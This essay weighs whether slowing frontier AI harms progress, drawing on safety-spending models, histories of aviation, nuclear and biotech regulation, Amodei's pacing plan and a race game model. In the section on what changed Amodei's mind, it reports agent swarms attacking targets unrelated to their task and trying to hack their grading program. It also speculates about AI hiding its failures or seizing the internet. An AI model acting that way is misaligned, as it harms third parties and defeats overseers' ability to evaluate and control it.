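Society can also reduce AI risk by spending money on safety instead of delaying development. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. He starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically assign to a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over two decades, that would be roughly 5% of output a year, though the right amount depends on how much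 the spending reduces the risk.

In Jones's main example, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. Even with such ineffective spending, the best amount is 15.8% of output every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best amount averages above 8% of output and is at least 1% in most cases. Jones finds cases in which society should spend nothing, mainly when the risk is low and spending would achieve little. These figures exclude future generations, and including them would raise the amounts.

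US output is large enough that 1% of it is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where Jones teaches. He told the school that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

If money can speed up safety research, it can shorten the delay needed. Suppose the risk today is 50% and extra funding makes it fall by 50% a year instead of 10%. Bostrom's formula then gives a delay of 3.9 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is about 3% instead of 19%. People who want AI's benefits soon therefore have their own reason to support a large safety budget. Nobody knows whether money could speed up the research that much, and some of the work may take time whatever the budget.

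### Waiting to learn

All these calculations start from a known risk, but nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI will be. Delay can therefore be valuable even if it does not make AI safer, because it gives people time to find out whether to go ahead.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a society that gradually learns whether a promising technology will cause a disaster. According to Jones's summary, delaying adoption can be best if some of the harm is irreversible, even when the benefits are large. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should usually adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs. If a more productive technology would also do more damage, the prospect of faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that do not bear all the damage will adopt the technology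 too fast.

Koh and Sanguanmoo, who recommend an adjustable cap on scaling, point out that earlier models included learning by waiting or learning by use, but not both. In *Technology Speed Limits*, waiting has option value because a company that holds back loses a year of benefits but can still stop if bad news arrives.

They also prove that, among policies that give the best worst-case protection, this cap is the only one a regulator would not later have reason to replace. A regulator who had announced a fixed ten-year ban, for instance, would want to lift it if convincing evidence of safety arrived after three years. Companies that expected this would have little reason to believe the announcement.

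Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. People start out thinking that the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. The more dangerous a system is, the more likely it is to fail a test. If the system were tested immediately, a pass would lower the average estimate to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and delay longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom warns that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision.

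## Did safety rules help or hold back earlier technologies?

Any calculation of how much delay is worthwhile has to assume what people would lose by waiting and what harm they would avoid. Earlier technologies provide some real examples. In Asterisk, Collier said that some technical AI safety researchers check their views against history by asking whether, under their principles, people should have delayed the printing press.

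Crawford, who belongs to the progress movement, defends safety rules. In an essay on the philosophy of safety, he argues that safety is one of the ways technology improves, like speed and cost. For example, engineers developed the air brake for trains mainly to prevent accidents. Drug trials delay new medicines, but he counts better trials as progress in medicine. He accepts that safety often involves trade-offs, and thinks societies can be too cautious about some risks and too careless about others. He thinks the drawbacks of airport screening far outweigh its benefits, while laboratories may do too little to stop pathogens escaping.

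If Crawford is right, a rule can slow the development of new capabilities and still be part of progress. But one reader commented that people often exaggerate or even invent risks, and that society has become less tolerant of risk without really deciding to. Another objected to a line in Crawford's draft that gave no reason to stop improving safety while any risk remained, arguing that precautions have diminishing returns and that people who forget this end up with nonsensical regulation. Crawford added a discussion of trade-offs to the final version. Only evidence can show whether a particular rule's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and the answer has varied a great deal between technologies.

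### Commercial aviation

American airlines developed under federal regulation that the aviation industry had requested. Industry leaders believed that aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential unless the government improved safety standards, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for both promoting air travel and making it safer. Officials began to license pilots, certify that aircraft were fit to fly, and investigate accidents.

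Certification can catch faults that engineers know to look for, but investigators find the others, usually after somebody has died. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots but had no way of warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

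The FAA started a programme for reporting such incidents in 1975, but received no reports in six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that another body would have to receive them. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in April 1976 and promised confidentiality. It has since received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. The reports helped shape a 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments such as landing.

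Flying has become much safer since then. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives these figures for the whole world:

| Period | Risk of death per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Over the same period, air traffic grew from roughly 300 million passengers in 1970 (World Bank) to nearly 5 billion in 2025 (ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation). At the 1968–1977 death rate, 5 billion boardings a year would result in about 14,000 deaths, but ICAO counted 387 in 2025.

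The number of fatal airline accidents in a single year depends on which flights people count. ICAO found that it fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, whereas IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that it rose from seven to eight. The longer trend is clearer: Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* reports IATA figures of one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

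It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from rules. Arnold Barnett, who co-wrote the study behind the table, credits better technology, training and the work of safety agencies, but the study did not test why deaths fell. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes. Passengers in the most dangerous group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in 2018–2022 as those in the safest group. Airlines everywhere buy most of their large jets from the same few manufacturers, so the difference probably has more to do with training, airports and oversight than with the aircraft. But poor countries have less money for all three, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation. At the least, a century of strict rules did not stop flying from becoming cheap and common.

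### Nuclear power in the United States

Andreessen, Crawford and Collier all think that excessive caution held back American nuclear power. Construction did become slower and more expensive. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. Costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants finished after 1979, the year of a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. These are "overnight" costs in 2010 dollars, which exclude interest during construction.

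Safety rules for nuclear plants multiplied while the plants were being built. Federal regulators had 21 guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. They often applied changes to unfinished plants, so builders sometimes had to tear out completed work. A 1971 court ruling on environmental review affected 88 reactors at stages from planning to licensing. Plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median construction time 2.2 times that of earlier plants and a median cost 2.8 times as high.

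Pielke argues that none of this was inevitable. France built its first standard series in 65 to 90 months per reactor, with only modest cost increases. South Korea built one fixed design repeatedly and cut construction costs, excluding interest, by about 40% between its first reactor and its latest.

Pielke also cites *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), which found that indirect costs caused 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs include engineers' and supervisors' time, some of which went on meeting new safety requirements, but they also include temporary buildings and payroll taxes, so the 72% figure does not measure the effect of regulation.

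Eash-Gates and colleagues made a more detailed estimate for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction. They acknowledge that safety rules also had effects they could not separate out, such as on workers' morale. Poor management also contributed. In interviews, construction workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and in a survey at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of the lost time. The building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the cost of a plant, so the 30% figure cannot be assumed to hold for the whole plant.

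Researchers disagree about what other countries' experience shows. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, criticized earlier studies for looking almost entirely at the United States and France. They used data on 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive, according to a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, where two of them worked.

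In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the cost of a delay. They thought the same data showed rising costs almost everywhere from the 1970s onwards. The exception was South Korea, whose figures came from its nuclear utility and were not independently audited. They agreed that Three Mile Island led to expensive new requirements, but pointed out that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident, when utilities were already struggling with competition and unpredictable demand for electricity.

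Construction times and costs also varied widely among plants under the same national rules. St. Lucie-2 in Florida was under construction at the time of the accident, yet its builders finished in six years at $3,100 per kilowatt. Regulation probably explains a substantial part of the American cost increase, especially where regulators changed the requirements during construction, but the evidence does not support blaming it for the whole increase.

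The benefits are harder to measure, because nobody can count the meltdowns stricter rules prevented. One reader of Crawford's essay suggested international regulation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons as well as nuclear power. Crawford doubted that cheap nuclear power would have spread weapons much faster.

An industry that stops building also loses the ability to build. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the only American reactors started and finished this century, cost about $35 billion. Pielke cites a government report that attributed the cost partly to faulty components and a workforce with no recent experience, after 30 years with almost no reactor construction. Vogtle 4 cost less than Vogtle 3. This supports Crawford's view that progress is fragile and may not simply resume after a long delay.

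### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene. Mertz gave up the experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

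In July 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria types of drug resistance that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California to decide how to continue. They agreed to build containment into the design of each experiment and to match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned their recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded.

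The NIH began to relax the rules little more than two years later, in late 1978. It did so partly because biologists had discovered that animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot process, which made bacteria less likely to produce dangerous animal proteins by accident. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for many experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which researchers used in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

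Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors of gene cloning, co-founded Genentech in 1976. Cloning the natural human insulin gene would have required a laboratory with the strictest level of containment, so Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial gene, which the safety rules did not cover. The rules changed the company's method but did not stop it from making insulin. By September 1978 its scientists had done so by putting the artificial gene into bacteria.

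Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge that the fears at Asilomar were "greatly overstated". They still call the episode a remarkable success, because researchers learned more about the risks, the NIH loosened the rules, and an enormous range of useful products followed. A pause of several months followed by adjustable rules let researchers find out how serious the risks were with fairly little disruption. A critic could argue from the same facts that the precautions were unnecessary, but nobody knew that in 1975.

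The episode is less reassuring about whether competitors obey rules. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes with a plasmid the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, the group kept working with the clones and only later destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

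### New medicines after 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children around 1960, most of them outside the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration had not approved the drug because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. In 1962, Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

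In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs reaching Americans had fallen from about 40 a year in the decade before the law requiring proof that drugs worked to about 16 a year afterwards. He concluded that patients had lost far more by missing good drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the number had been falling since the late 1950s, and that many of the missing drugs would have had little medical value. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require such proof. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law therefore probably caused some, but not all, of the American decline.

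Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market using the older requirement to show safety, so the case is weaker evidence for the 1962 law than people often assume. The law's new requirement to show effectiveness mainly protected patients from drugs that did nothing, some of which also had harmful side effects. The FDA applied it to about 3,400 products already on sale and found that roughly 1,000 did not work.

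### Why the results differed

These four histories show that safety regulation does not, as a general rule, hold back progress in practice, though particular rules may. They also suggest what determines whether a rule does.

Regulators do better when they find out quickly whether a rule is working. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, and their crews report thousands of minor incidents every month. Biologists could repeat an experiment within weeks. Nuclear regulators had few serious accidents to learn from, and each plant took years to build, so lessons from one reactor often came when another was already half built.

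It also helps if regulators can loosen a rule, or at least avoid changing it when a change would be most disruptive. The NIH started with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence came in, while American nuclear rules mostly accumulated. Aviation rules have accumulated too, but authorities usually apply new design standards to new types of aircraft, and order changes to existing ones when they find a specific danger.

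Regulators' incentives matter as well. Crawford notes that the public blames the FDA for deaths from a drug it approved, but not for deaths that a drug it blocked could have prevented. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls those unseen deaths the "invisible graveyard". In 1992 Congress gave the FDA an incentive to reduce them by letting it charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines, and typical approval times fell by about half over the following decade.

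Aviation officials had to promote flying from the start, and the NIH wanted the research it funded to succeed. By contrast, in 1975 Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, with a commission that only regulated it. That change cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of guides had begun to rise earlier.

A regulator that wants an industry to succeed may also be too lenient. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A regulator needs to be accountable for being too lenient as well as too strict, and these cases don't show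 how to balance the two risks.

### When the first failure could be the last

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people become safer mainly through trial and error. He warned that if nobody may try anything until they know how it will turn out, they also lose the chance to reduce the dangers they already face. Aviation strongly supports his argument. But pilots could learn from the TWA crash only because it killed just the people on one aeroplane. If the first serious failure of a technology killed everyone, nobody could learn from it.

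Even in aviation, preventing the rarest disasters remains a challenge, according to ICAO. One crash accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths ICAO counted in 2025.

Recombinant DNA looks like a closer match for AI, because the researchers acted before anyone had been hurt. But the danger turned out to be small, so the episode is not evidence that their precautions would have contained a large one. The San Francisco laboratory that ignored the rules for a few weeks did no known harm, but the same breach with a dangerous organism might have caused a disaster.

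Smaller failures can still give a warning, as the near miss at Dulles would have done if other airlines had heard about it. AI companies could share reports of incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in through a confidential system like NASA's. This would help prevent any catastrophe that resembles earlier, smaller failures, but it would help less with an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control. Pilots report their mistakes because they also want to survive, whereas a misaligned system might hide its own.

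Crawford wants people to look for dangers early, but warns that theory can't reveal all of them without experience. For example, nobody at first suspected that X-rays were harmful. He therefore wants any ban on research to be narrow or temporary, and suggests that experiments that make pathogens more dangerous are a good candidate for a narrow ban.

Bad regulation would harm AI development in much the same ways it harmed earlier technologies. Changing requirements could disrupt projects already under way, and a long halt could scatter skilled teams or delay medicines. The benefits of regulating AI are much harder to infer from history, because people survived every earlier technology and could correct their mistakes. Someone who thinks AI has a negligible chance of causing extinction can reasonably treat the nuclear experience as a warning against strict rules. But a person who puts the chance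 at 10% could accept everything Pielke and Peltzman found about the harms of regulation and still favor rules that would remove a good part of the risk.

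## Is a call to slow frontier AI a call against progress?

A person can want safe aeroplanes and careful biology without opposing progress. Frontier AI is a harder case because many people who fear it also expect it to do more good than any earlier invention. When they ask companies to slow down, they are asking everyone to wait longer for those benefits. Whether that makes them opponents of progress depends on what they would slow and what rivals would do in the meantime.

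### What each proposal would stop

Until late 2022, many people who worried about AI thought trying to slow it down was hopeless or slightly disreputable. Katja Grace, who runs a research project on the future of AI, challenged this view in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She pointed out that societies often hold back technologies that somebody wants, such as human cloning. She also argued that choosing between technologies doesn't make anyone a Luddite, and that someone who expects an AI to destroy the world can leave it out of their ideal future as reasonably as they would leave out radioactive toothpaste.

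That is a good reply to the charge of hating technology, but only for people who share her view of the danger. One of her examples shows that societies can restrain a technology, but it also helps her opponents by showing that the restraint can last far too long. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

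In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said this was not a pause on AI development in general, and asked researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer and more accurate. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies carried on training.

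Proposals from 2026 range from much stricter than the letter to much milder:

| Proposal | Example | What it would stop | What it would leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Krueger's indefinite international moratorium | Development of stronger frontier models, with no end date | Existing models and their uses |
| Pause | The 2023 letter | Training above a set level, for a set time | Everything below that level, including safety work |
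| Pacing | Amodei's plan | Gains in capability that outrun safety work | Training and research, at a slower rate |
| Limit on one kind of research | A waiting period for new models | The use of a new model to build a stronger one | Its use for everything else |

Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a blog post about the statement that employees of AI companies signed in July. According to the post, almost all the signatories want better chatbots, medicine and science, but not superintelligence in 2027.

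### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei (2026) calls for pacing frontier AI but does not seem to oppose progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also makes a personal case against delay, writing that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

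He also took time to accept the case for slowing down. He thinks the 2023 letter made little sense at the time because nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people significantly, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. As recently as January 2026, he said in Davos that companies could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

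Two developments had changed Amodei's mind by September. One was recursive self-improvement. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it is getting better at helping to build its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, since AI can write a lot of code that achieves little. Better evidence came in November, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

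Research also requires judgement about which ideas to try. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. The post acknowledges that such results cannot show when AI will do all of the research.

The other development was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He thinks such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet (a network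 of hijacked computers), and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He adds that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

His forecast of a swarm taking over the internet goes well beyond what happened in July, and he may be wrong about the date. The case for slowing down depends on both developments. If models were improving slowly, companies could correct misbehaving agents between generations, and if the agents were reliably aligned, rapid improvement would be less frightening.

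### Three steps and a waiting period

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
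2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so some of this would need the government's help.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying. According to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el "dilema más difícil"* (2026), the subjects would include military uses of biology and AI's ability to improve itself.

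Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explained that companies would spend the time on alignment, more careful operations and testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Bostrom similarly argued that a pause achieves most once researchers have the real system to study.

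On 30 November Amodei followed this with proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

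The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals. A company that has trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency extend the period substantially. He wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next without any person understanding what is happening. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and may lengthen it.

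The rule applies to a narrow range of work. On the first day after training, the company could still offer the new model to hospitals or use it for alignment research, provided it had passed its other safety checks. Older models could still help build the next one. For a few weeks, the company could use its strongest model for safety work but not to increase capability, which makes the waiting period a form of differential technological development.

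Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has estimated how much delay this would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumes that companies apply the rule from January 2027 to every small improvement in their models, which he calls generous. His estimates are medians from very wide ranges:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
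|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These delays equal roughly one waiting period before AI automates AI research and two before it automates office work. By contrast, Lifland thinks Anthropic's recent six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued.

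### Support and opposition

Several of Amodei's competitors backed him within a day or two of the September essay. Altman promised to let embedded evaluators into OpenAI too, but did not think companies had to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

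Musk wrote "Dario is right". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in July he had suggested companies give competitors early access to new models to look for security risks. Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, said the details needed work but the direction was correct, and linked the plan to his own proposal for an industry body to test frontier models before release. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors and in the same post called for AI's benefits to spread faster.

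Critics questioned Amodei's motives. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said companies could just agree not to build superintelligence, and demanding regulation first would look like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest companies of forming a cartel. Huang had argued a week earlier that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. Anthropic had faced similar suspicions in June, when it called for restraint days after confidentially filing to go public, as Scientific American noted.

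Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Rules on frontier AI could hardly both ruin the leading companies and secure their dominance, so at most one of these criticisms can be right. Either way, a company can profit from a policy that is good for everyone else, so Amodei's motives are a reason to check his evidence, but they don't settle whether slowing down would harm progress.

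Trump also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Yet two weeks later he persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page safety accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Huang said at the signing that trust and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust through safety. Trump and Huang had both called the alarm about AI excessive, yet they accepted a version of Amodei's first step, so the remaining dispute is mostly over speed.

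Chinese officials and state media objected for other reasons. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's technology, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. China's foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering" and confrontation could disrupt efforts to govern AI globally, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*.

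Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. He would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than block models that fail safety tests, because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably.

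Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposed laws but complains that Amodei asserts, without explaining why, that people can build AI safely. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. That is a fair request, since someone who opposes a pause only because of China holds a different view from someone who would oppose it anyway for the sake of AI's benefits.

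### What people would lose by waiting

The same estimates that disappoint Lifland ought to reassure accelerationists. If a 90-day wait delays the automation of office work by no more than about five months, it is hard to call that the end of progress. On the break-even figures given earlier, someone who counts only people now alive would accept a five-month delay if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points. Those figures assume that every benefit of AI is delayed by the full five months.

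Slowing frontier AI probably wouldn't hold back progress much. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption lags behind capability, and people are still learning to use the models they have. A hospital that has not yet introduced last year's model loses little if next year's arrives in May instead of January.

This argument has limits. People often ignore a technology because it isn't yet good enough, so a better model may spread within months even if a worse one stalled. Some of the benefits Amodei expects, including cures for most major diseases, may also require models far beyond today's. If they do, wider use of existing models would not save people who die waiting for a cure, as Amodei's father did. The loss grows with the delay, so it is a much stronger objection to Lifland's delay of many years than to Amodei's of a few months.

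Supporters of pacing also say that a catastrophe would end progress. Extinction plainly would, but a smaller disaster could also do lasting damage. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, yet it led to expensive new requirements for nuclear plants. If a swarm of agents shut down the internet, politicians might hurriedly impose much harsher rules than a 90-day wait. Even an accelerationist who finds the idea of extinction absurd could accept modest limits now to make that outcome less likely.

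An accelerationist might reply that modest limits usually become stricter. Amodei's proposed agency could lengthen the waiting period substantially and, like the FDA, might get the blame for accidents but not for delays. Earlier cases support both sides. The NIH soon relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA, but the ban on strep vaccine trials lasted for decades.

Legislators could reduce the danger by making the waiting period expire unless they voted to renew it. Anyone who wanted to keep it would then have to show that it was still useful. A pause that lasts until researchers know with high confidence how to build superintelligence safely has no such safeguard, and it would become permanent if they never found out. Its supporters may think this is the right outcome, but then they cannot promise the public that the benefits will only be delayed.

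### If one side slows down and the other doesn't

Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down. A simple model helps show when a rival's refusal is a good objection to slowing down. Suppose countries A and B are building powerful AI, and each must choose whether to race or pace itself. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it is certain to finish first. Without a catastrophe, finishing first is worth 100 to a country and finishing second is worth 40. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing.

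Suppose A and B are competing to build frontier AI. First place is worth 100, second place 40 and a catastrophe 0. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 15% if only one races and 30% if both race. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first, so the average prize is 70. A can then expect 0.95 × 70, or about 67, if both slow down, and 0.7 × 70 = 49 if both race. If A races alone, it comes first and can expect 0.85 × 100 = 85. If B races alone, A can expect 0.85 × 40 = 34. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and can expect 49 each, although they could have expected about 67 if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

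Two changes to the numbers give different results. In the other rows of the table, the risk rises to 40% if one country races and 60% if both do:

| Assumptions | Both pace | A races alone | B races alone | Both race | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk, second place worth 40 | 67 | 85 | 34 | 49 | Race, whatever B does |
| Higher risk, second place worth 40 | 67 | 60 | 24 | 28 | Do the same as B |
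| Higher risk, second place worth 80 | 86 | 60 | 48 | 36 | Pace, whatever B does |
| Higher risk, second place worth nothing | 48 | 60 | 0 | 20 | Race, whatever B does |

The numbers are invented, and real countries have more than two choices and can change their minds. But the model shows that the phrase "arms race" obscures two separate disagreements, over how dangerous racing is and how bad coming second would be. Grace made part of this point in 2022, when she argued that an ordinary arms race is a poor comparison if the winner's AI is likely to kill the winner too.

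When Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he treats second place as nearly worthless. If he is right, racing makes sense even at the higher risk. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Military power also depends on things like factories, energy and alliances, so a small lead in AI models might not bring domination. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

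In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a broader case against the argument from rivalry. Since 2022, he writes, governments have commonly believed that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He thinks giving them up won't bring a lasting lead, faster innovation or greater national security. Leads are already shrinking, since by his figures the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Clear rules can help innovation by attracting investment, and environmental standards helped create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. Weaker rules harm security because they give enemies better tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and eventually lead to AI that nobody can control. He concludes that if every country gives up its rules to compete, all of them become less safe.

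Abiri's point about short leads is a good reason not to give up permanent safeguards for a temporary advantage. But it also supports the case against pausing, because a country that is only a few months ahead can lose its lead by pausing for that long. His claim about innovation is true of some rules but not others, as the histories of aviation and nuclear power suggest. He describes a prisoner's dilemma, and showing that both players would gain by changing course does not show how either could change course alone.

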